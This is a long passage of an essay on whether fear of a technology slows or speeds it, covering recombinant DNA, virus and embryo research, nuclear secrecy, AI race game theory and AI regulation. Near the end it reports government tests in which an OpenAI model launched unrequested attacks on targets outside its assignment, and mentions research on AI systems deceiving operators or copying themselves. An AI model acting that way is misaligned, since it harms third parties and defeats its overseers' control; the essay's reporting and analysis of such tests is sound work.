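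While the strict rules lasted, ambitious laboratories looked for ways to comply with them or avoid them. Several groups were racing to clone the gene for human insulin, which required a P4 laboratory. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard went to one in Britain but cloned only rat genes there. In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, his colleagues kept working with the results for a time before destroying them. Boyer, who had co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech, had chemists synthesize the insulin gene because the guidelines did not cover artificial genes. Genentech won the race in 1978. Yi argues that without Asilomar somebody else might have won, and one of the chemists recalled that the controversy had changed the plan. In this case, worry influenced the method and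 perhaps the winner, but bacteria were making human insulin within about three years of Asilomar.

Some work moved abroad to escape oversight. In 1980 an American investigator went to Italy and Israel to carry out the first gene transfers into human patients. NIH later barred him from funding for misleading regulators, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014).

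### Good steering or a narrow agenda?

Berg thought the scientists had steered their field well. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) he credits them with winning public trust by raising the danger themselves, even though this held back some of their own research. Because they acted before opponents had organised, they got flexible guidelines instead of a law that would have been hard to repeal. Researchers have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

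That record is weak evidence that the precautions prevented anything. Berg himself accepts that the people who saw no danger were right about the science, and most of those experiments took place after the rules had been relaxed. The better argument for Asilomar is that the scientists didn't know this in 1974 and found out after only a short delay. Their rules also included a way to admit that they had been too cautious, which few rules made in response to alarm do.

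Critics think the scientists kept the important questions for themselves. Baltimore opened the Asilomar meeting by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and the use of gene splicing in weapons. The organisers considered inviting the biologist Ethan Signer, but he wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, and they left him out. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that defining the problem as leaks from laboratories made every other concern look like public ignorance. They see the later fight over modified crops as people around the world reopening questions that Asilomar had closed.

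Berg and Singer reply that they narrowed the agenda deliberately, because they had three days and the other applications were still speculative. This is a fair defence of leaving out crops. European hostility to modified food had separate causes, including mad cow disease, and a 1975 session on farming is unlikely to have prevented it.

The defence is weaker for weapons and money. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, regrets the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons. In 1982 the NIH committee declined to ban recombinant DNA from such weapons because the United States and the Soviet Union had already signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union was secretly breaking that treaty at the time, with a programme that included genetic engineering.

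Commercial interests were also involved. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in the names of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter calling for the halt. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety talks. Cohen said he would gain nothing personally, and Stanford suggested it could use its licences to make companies follow the rules. Still, the public was supposed to trust the scientists' judgement about risk, so it had reason to want to know who stood to profit.

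Asilomar's organisers got most of what they wanted, and their worry was a cause, since they acted against their immediate interests and gave fear of accidents as their reason. The radical scientists in Boston got very little. The outcome also depended on conditions that are hard to reproduce. NIH paid for nearly all the research and could withdraw its money, while the companies that would profit barely existed. Berg doubted that the model would work for later disputes, in which people had more money at stake and disagreed about ethics as well as danger.

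### Viruses and embryos

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered a deadly bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, but critics feared that a leak could start a pandemic. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause this work for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. After accidents with anthrax and flu viruses at federal laboratories in 2014, the American government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous to mammals.

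Francis Collins, then director of NIH, told The New York Times that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had later let ten of them continue as exceptions. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced case-by-case review. By early 2019, reviewers had approved new work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka. The pause delayed specific experiments, but the number of projects doesn't show how much knowledge was lost or risk avoided.

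The restriction applied only to US federal funding for experiments that officials judged to fall under it. During the pause, NIH decided that the rule did not cover work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, and helped pay for it. Scientists still argue about that decision. The collaboration began before the pause, so it isn't evidence that the pause drove research to China. In May 2025, after years of dispute over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous research of this kind until officials had written stricter rules.

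Restraint on editing human embryos began in much the same way as the halt of 1974. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, had made it practical to alter an embryo's genes, and the resulting person would pass the changes on. In March 2015 Berg, Baltimore and others called for a worldwide moratorium on births from edited embryos. Researchers in several countries continued to edit embryos in the laboratory without starting a pregnancy. That limit held until November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later.

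He had known about the scientists' objections and went ahead in secret, so the moratorium failed to stop him. But almost all his colleagues condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov announced similar plans in 2019 but did not go ahead after the health ministry called them premature. In a 2020 survey of national policies, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, five of them with exceptions, and that no country expressly permitted them.

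By the end of 2025 nobody had announced another birth from an edited embryo. Fear of prison and disgrace probably contributed, but so did the risk of damaging other parts of the genome and the fact that most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. The restraint may be weakening. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American company with about $30 million to study embryo editing, had looked at working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates.

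### Measuring what a field loses

We can't tell how much research a restriction prevented by looking only at the restricted field, because a young field may keep growing even while it loses a great deal of research. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern found a way around this problem in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue, to existing cell lines. He did so because he objected morally to destroying embryos, not because he feared accidents.

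Furman and colleagues took important early papers on stem cells and separately counted the later papers by American and foreign authors that cited them. They did the same for RNA interference, a gene-silencing method that was about as new but not affected by the policy. Comparing American authors with foreign ones accounts for changes in stem-cell research everywhere, and comparing stem cells with RNA interference accounts for changes in American biology generally.

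Suppose, with invented numbers, that foreign research grew equally fast in both fields, while American papers rose from 100 a year to 200 on RNA interference but only from 100 to 125 on stem cells. Without the policy, American stem-cell papers should also have reached 200 a year, so the field grew but still fell 75 papers, or 37.5%, short of that level.

By one estimate based on citations, American stem-cell research fell 35–40% short of its expected level under limits on federal funding, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then partly recovered. Researchers at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators led the recovery, presumably because they could find other money or work with cells that federal funds could not support. Citations are an imperfect measure of research, and the method assumes that stem-cell research would otherwise have kept pace with the comparison field. Even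 so, the study suggests that a fairly modest limit on funding can have a large effect that fades within a few years, and that scientists with fewer connections are hurt more. There is no comparable estimate for the moratorium of 1974.

### AI researchers

No one has made such an estimate for AI either, although AI researchers have been warning about their own field for more than a decade. The best evidence is the number of people who work on AI safety, which is research on making AI systems reliable and keeping them under human control. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full time on the technical side, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 on policy and other non-technical questions, up from 100. These totals are rough because he listed organisations and partly guessed at their staff numbers.

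The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that the yearly output of AI safety papers roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, but that they still made up only about 2% of AI research, which was also growing fast. More researchers also seem to share the concern about AI than know the ideas behind it. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", a basic idea in AI safety that systems with very different goals may all seek power or resources as a means to them.

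Worry clearly brought in some of the money, because the funders gave it as their reason. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that fears AI could cause a catastrophe, offered about $40 million for technical safety research. The British government's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund in July. It is less certain how much research these grants added, since companies need AI systems that follow instructions anyway and would have paid for some of the same work.

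The evidence on publication consists of individual cases. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, an AI model that reads and writes DNA. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. This is the closest AI researchers have come to the built-in safety of the 1970s, when biologists used weakened bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory. But other scientists later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on viral DNA, which anyone can try because the model is public. People can undo this safeguard on purpose much more easily than the bacteria could have lost theirs by accident.

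Secrecy is also weak evidence of caution. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers for six months, largely to keep an advantage over competitors. A count of unpublished papers would include those withheld for this reason as well as those withheld for fear of misuse.

Staff moves are easier to count but just as hard to interpret. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted more attention to safety, and the company has used its reputation for safety to recruit. It also offered valuable shares and a popular product, and SignalFire's data don't show which of these attracted the engineers. Whatever their reasons,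 those who moved were still working for a frontier developer.

We have only anecdotes about people who quit or refuse work because they fear AI. The Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 followed Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research there and left in February with a public warning that the world was in peril. Nobody has published a study of whether any project slowed after its worried staff left, and Mertz's experience suggests that others usually finish the work.

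Refusing as a group has had more visible results, though the best-known case concerned military use rather than loss of control. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in February 2025.

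## Can worry speed up what it fears?

Some people who fear a technology build it themselves, because they expect somebody to build it anyway and trust the likely builder less than they trust themselves. If their rivals think the same way, both hurry, and the technology arrives sooner than if nobody had worried. Physicists who feared a German atomic bomb reasoned like this in 1939, and so did founders of several leading AI companies.

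### How two cautious rivals end up racing

Grace worked through the logic in a simple game. Two players, A and B, each decide whether to build a powerful machine. Building costs a player one unit. If anybody builds, there is a 50% chance that the machine destroys everything, which costs both players ten units. If they survive and only one of them has built, the builder takes ten units from the other. The average results are:

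| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −10, B: −1 |
| **A builds** | A: −1, B: −10 | A: −6, B: −6 |

If A is sure that B will hold back, A should hold back too, since 0 is better than −1. If A is sure that B will build, A should build, since −6 is better than −10. Each player wants to copy the other, and both do best if nobody builds.

But A can't be sure that B will hold back. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B will build. Holding back then gives A an average of −2 (20% of −10), and so does building (20% of −6 plus 80% of −1). If A thinks the chance is higher than 20%, A does better to build. B makes the same calculation about A, and also knows that A may be suspicious. So two players who both dread the machine can each have good reasons to build it, and end up with −6 instead of 0.

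Whether A and B build the machine depends on how dangerous they think it is. If both put the chance of disaster at 60%, A builds only if it thinks B is more likely than not to build. Above 90%, neither builds, whatever the other does. Below 45%, each builds even if it fully trusts the other not to, because the prize for building alone outweighs the danger. Game theorists call this last case a prisoner's dilemma. The version in the table is a trust dilemma, in which each player will keep an agreement as long as it expects the other to.

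Verification can stop the race in either situation. In the trust dilemma, inspectors remove A's reason to build if they make A more than 80% confident that B is holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, that confidence isn't enough, but inspectors can still help if they would discover a builder early enough for the other player to catch up. Neither player could then win by building alone, so each would be choosing between 0 if neither builds and a loss if both do.

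Self-confidence makes a race more likely. Suppose A thinks B's machine would have a 50% chance of causing disaster, but that its own would have only a 30% chance because A is more careful. Building alone is now worth +3 to A, so A builds even if it fully trusts B not to build. B may be just as confident in its own care and build for the same reason.

The game may also make racing look more sensible than it is, because in it a second builder adds no danger. If a race instead raised the chance of disaster from 50% to 60%, and destruction were ten times as bad as defeat, A should hold back even if B were certain to build, averaging −55 rather than −61. Grace also made a fuller model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of A's safety work benefits B. With one set of numbers that she thought seemed to favor racing, A does best by putting all its effort into safety,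 because making B's machine safer is worth more to A than a chance of winning.

People don't necessarily calculate like this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a development race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

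When the researchers then looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe moves, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. These patterns need to be tested in a new experiment because the researchers hadn't predicted them. Another limitation is that a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Still, the experiment suggests that people respond more to a rival's recklessness than to the size of the danger.

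### The physicists who tried to keep a secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began to worry about nuclear weapons in 1933, before anyone knew how to make them. He had thought of a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases neutrons that break up others. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few trusted countries. Leading British physicists thought his scheme was unworkable and disliked secrecy on principle, as the historian Weart recounted in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

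In January 1939 Szilard learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi said "Nuts!" He thought there was only about a 10% chance that splitting uranium would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and that caution meant playing down the possibility, whereas Szilard thought it meant assuming a chain reaction would happen.

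On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question. He warned of bombs and said he might send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay publication because most of the group wanted to.

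Szilard's side still hoped to hide how many neutrons each split nucleus released, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. His friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to support the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted that a bomb was practical or that the secret could be kept.

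Joliot refused because he believed in open science and expected somebody else to publish first if he waited, which might cost him the funding for his research on nuclear power. As far as he knew, the plan came from two refugees with little influence. He also thought that a bomb was many years away and that private manuscripts would leak anyway. These were all sensible reasons, and several reflected doubt that others would keep the agreement, as in the game. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have reduced that doubt.

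According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an American government history, self-censorship largely collapsed after that, and the Columbia group published too. On 22 April the French team announced an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. Two days later the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German War Office about a possible new explosive. They said the first country to use it would have an unsurpassable advantage. The earlier papers might have been enough to prompt the letter, but this was the reaction Szilard had feared.

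Szilard had more success in 1940, when Fermi agreed not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing too many. A physicist in Germany tested graphite that was less pure and got a discouraging result, and the Germans relied on scarce heavy water instead. Some writers credit Szilard's secrecy for that choice, while some historians think the German army had already decided that pure graphite would be too expensive. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, also held back a paper on how a reactor could make the material for a bomb. That year, American physicists set up a committee to screen such work.

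Withholding research from publication can also reveal that it is secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing anything about splitting uranium. He correctly guessed why, and urged Stalin to start a bomb programme. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites Grace's conclusion that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best.

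### From secrecy to the bomb

In July 1939, three months after Joliot's refusal, Szilard calculated that a reactor of uranium and graphite looked promising, and he began urging the American government to hurry. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* describes how he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got his old friend Albert Einstein to sign it, because Roosevelt knew of Einstein but not of Szilard. The letter warned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized in Czechoslovakia, and asked for faster research and a secure supply of uranium. Szilard's fear hadn't changed since February. He had wanted secrecy while he thought it could keep the bomb from Germany, and when he lost that hope, he wanted America to build the bomb first.

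Einstein's letter did less than many people think. After it reached Roosevelt in October, he appointed a committee, which initially provided $6,000 for research. The United States committed to building a bomb only in late 1941, after British scientists reported that a few kilograms of a rare form of uranium would be enough. But that British work grew out of a memorandum by two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who also feared that Germany was ahead. So even if the letter changed little, fear of a German bomb was a main reason the Allies built theirs when they did.

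The German effort turned out to be small, with fewer than a hundred scientists, while the American project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. The German army decided in early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The German scientists never achieved a chain reaction. An Allied intelligence team learned most of this from papers it found in Strasbourg in November 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned there was no German bomb to fear, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

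Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Americans tested their first bomb. The Nuclear Museum notes that Szilard, who had wanted atomic weapons before the Nazis got them, organised a petition in July against using them in the war.

The physicists' fear was reasonable. German scientists had discovered how to split uranium, Germany had uranium mines, and a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been a catastrophe. Even a modest chance of that could justify building the bomb first. But Germany was further from a bomb than they thought, and by the time they found out, the American project no longer depended on the fear that had started it.

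Something similar happened with the missile gap. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that it might have as many as 500 long-range missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that America was falling behind, and sped up missile production after he took office. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate of existing Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The real number was about four. The United States went on to deploy a thousand of one type of missile alone, and the Soviet Union, which was in fact behind, began its own buildup. The agencies corrected their mistake only after the government had made commitments it was reluctant to reverse.

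### AI companies founded on concern

Shane Legg said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. A year earlier, he had founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis met their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky, a writer, had long warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Elon Musk also invested, and said in 2014 that he did so to keep an eye on the technology, not for the return. Google bought DeepMind that year.

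OpenAI began as a response to that purchase. In a May 2015 email made public in Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sam Altman told Musk he had wondered whether anybody could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded that the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI." Szilard had made the same argument about Germany. In a later email, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress.

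These emails are better evidence than most founders' stories because Altman and Musk wrote them in private, years before the lawsuit. They are still imperfect evidence, since Altman wanted money from Musk, who was known to fear Google's plans for AI. Altman also saw the commercial appeal of AI. A very hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams quotes him saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that fears an AI catastrophe, gave OpenAI $30 million and got a seat on its board.

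OpenAI recognised the danger of a race. In its 2018 charter it promised to stop competing and start helping if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, for example with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But the promise covered only rivals that OpenAI considered careful, and each company can find reasons to doubt that the others are.

Some of OpenAI's staff came to doubt the company, and a group of them left to found Anthropic. Anthropic raised its first large investment, $124 million, in a 2021 round led by Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor who also funds research on AI risk. It has since called its strategy a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have companies focused on safety at the frontier. In March 2023, Musk signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI models and registered a new AI company, xAI.

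So the founders kept responding to earlier companies that other worried people had founded or funded. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The history of both companies makes the claim plausible, though Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic. Some people who could build AI heard Yudkowsky's warnings and concluded that they should build it.

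#### Would large models have come anyway?

One objection is that somebody else would have built large language models without OpenAI. Google researchers published the basic design, the transformer, in 2017, and chip makers were making computing cheaper for everyone. Within about fifteen months of OpenAI describing GPT-3 in 2020, companies in China, South Korea and Israel had announced models of similar size. This shows that many companies could build such models once they knew it was worthwhile. But these companies already had GPT-3 as an example, so their announcements don't show how long they would have taken without it.

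The case that worry speeds up AI is stronger for products and investment than for research. Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 but didn't release it, partly because it feared for its reputation. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and also held it back, later explaining that it didn't want to speed up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and The Atlantic reported that it had hurried partly because of rumours that Anthropic had a rival chatbot. Google then declared an internal emergency and released its own chatbot within months. If The Atlantic is right, Anthropic's restraint failed partly because OpenAI couldn't see it, which is the problem that verification solves in the game.

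Nobody has measured how much time all this saved. The most useful evidence would be plans and budgets that Google and other companies wrote before GPT-3 and before ChatGPT, showing when they meant to train and release such systems. Early investors could say whether anyone else had offered DeepMind or OpenAI money on similar terms. Researchers could also compare language models with another area of AI before and after GPT-3, as economists did to measure the effect of limits on stem-cell funding. The comparison would be unreliable if that other area had borrowed ideas from GPT-3. The public evidence is consistent with an acceleration of anywhere from a few months to several years.

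The founders cared about more than speed. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all done safety research that a less worried company might have skipped, and the world may be safer with them at the frontier than with the companies most likely to replace them. But each company entered partly to reduce a danger from its rivals, and in doing so gave them another reason to hurry.

### The race with China

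The argument for building first is now most common in discussions of China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The Trump administration called its 2025 plan for AI "Winning the Race". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and includes his administration among those who cite the risk of losing ground as a reason to reject regulation. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan for superintelligence,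 with more than $53 billion of investment.

Some people want to race because they fear AI itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and use part of it, if necessary, to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed both that China would let this happen without attacking and that an American government with a lead would choose to use it for safety. Research by the philosopher Toby Ord, cited by Hatz, gives another reason for doubt. Ord found that spies got key ideas out of even the well-guarded Manhattan Project, and concluded that a leading AI team would have little time to spare.

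#### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is trying to beat America to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and note that the American government has let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the two countries were racing for survival. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that people and companies associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the race narrative. Many who tell this story, including technology companies, gain from lighter regulation.

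Their evidence about China's intentions is weaker than their evidence of American exaggeration. A government racing in secret wouldn't announce it, and Chinese companies are plainly competing to build better models. But competing to sell AI is different from racing to build a superintelligence that could dominate other countries. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses. The physicists of 1939 had no way to find out how far Germany had got, but American officials today can at least read Chinese research papers, test Chinese models and photograph data centres.

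#### The same fear as a case for agreement

Others see the race as a reason to seek agreement. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence might give its owner a decisive military advantage, but think this makes racing a mistake. They argue that China would have reason to attack American data centres before America won. A machine able to defeat a great power's army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end American democracy.

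They admit that a government could still choose to race. Suppose America believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if America doesn't. If Chinese domination seems as bad as destruction, a government concerned only with national survival will build superintelligence. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it from 20% to 5% would reverse that choice.

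People who disagree about such an agreement often assume different games. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone must lose under that formula, but only because the formula leaves out any disaster that would ruin both. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, a race 1 to each, racing alone 2 and pausing alone 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will too. With Grace's numbers, the threshold is 80%. All these numbers are invented, so claims that verification could be "far from perfect" and still suffice depend on how much better mutual restraint really is than a race.

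In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examined when a pause would serve a country's own interests. They assumed a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and varied the gap between two countries and how bad losing control would be. Closely matched rivals were the most likely to race. When losing control was assumed to be somewhat worse, a country with a clear lead might pause while the one behind kept going. Both would pause without needing to trust each other only if they thought losing control would be far worse than losing the race. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants such a pause, but the team still concludes that there currently seems to be little room for one. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

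By this reasoning, a government has more reason to accept a pause if it becomes more afraid of losing control of AI, but more reason to race if it becomes more afraid of China. Campaigners who warn about both may find that one warning offsets the effect of the other.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, days after the American plan appeared. His proposal may have been a bid for influence, and it did not include an offer to stop AI development. Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with joint research on safety, which could help whichever country gets to superintelligence first, even if nobody can verify a pause. Grace adds that if China is the only reason America won't limit AI, then China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect America to accept. American politicians who oppose limits only because of China should therefore welcome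 an agreement that inspectors could check, and those who would reject even that have some other reason for wanting to go fast.

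## What has concern about AI changed in laws and companies?

Google could drop its promise about weapons because no law required the company to keep it. Since 2023, people who worry about AI have sought firmer commitments by asking every leading developer to stop at once, persuading governments to test new systems, drafting bills and going to court. This work has produced some enforceable rules, along with promises that companies or governments later took back.

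### The letter of March 2023

Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, more than a thousand people signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). They called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all the main developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. The number of signatures later passed 30,000.

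No company announced a pause. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter calling for a six-month pause, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop them, and he blamed a "race to the bottom". In April 2023, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also criticised the letter, and OpenAI had only just released GPT-4. OpenAI, the leading company, may therefore have spent part of those six months doing roughly what the signatories asked, but for its own reasons.

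The signatories also wanted new regulators, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research, and they made more progress on some of these. By September 2023 the White House had collected voluntary safety commitments from AI companies and Britain was preparing a summit on frontier AI, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Axios credited the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI. That seems right, but much of this would probably have happened anyway, because ChatGPT had already alarmed governments and the EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the signatories had damaged their credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. He had a business to protect, but the developers did ignore the letter.

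### Institutes that can test but not forbid

In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced an AI summit in June, while policymakers were still "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). In November his government founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to examine the most advanced AI systems.

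In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the minister responsible described the release of ChatGPT as a shock to everyone. But worried researchers clearly influenced what the institute studies. One of its four original priorities was loss of control, which includes whether a system can deceive its operators or copy itself, and a minister is unlikely to have thought of that just from using a chatbot.

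The British government gave its new institute no means of slowing AI down, though Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios he was hopeful that the British process would do so. The new institute isn't a regulator, doesn't certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for release decisions. Ministers expected its work to increase the use of AI in Britain by making AI safer.

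The institute does provide information that nobody outside the companies had before. In September 2026 it reported on simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, with the company's filters against hacking switched off. The model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). The institute published the results 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra.

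Even this depends on access that others can refuse. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models they launched on 22 September with the British until American officials had tested them. Yet the American testing centre, which was created out of concern about AI, is not working properly and is in a worse state than the British one. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

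### A veto, then milder laws

California came closest to giving a government real power over frontier developers. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. Developers would also have needed a way to turn their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The state Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation.

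Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give people a false sense of security because it covered only large and expensive models. That objection supports a broader bill, but he also complained that this one applied strict standards to the most basic functions of large models. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) notes that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which very likely influenced him.

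The bill's main backers were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. They promised to keep working on such legislation in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Since January 2026, the law has required the largest frontier developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Developers may not punish employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not require the independent audits or the shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required.

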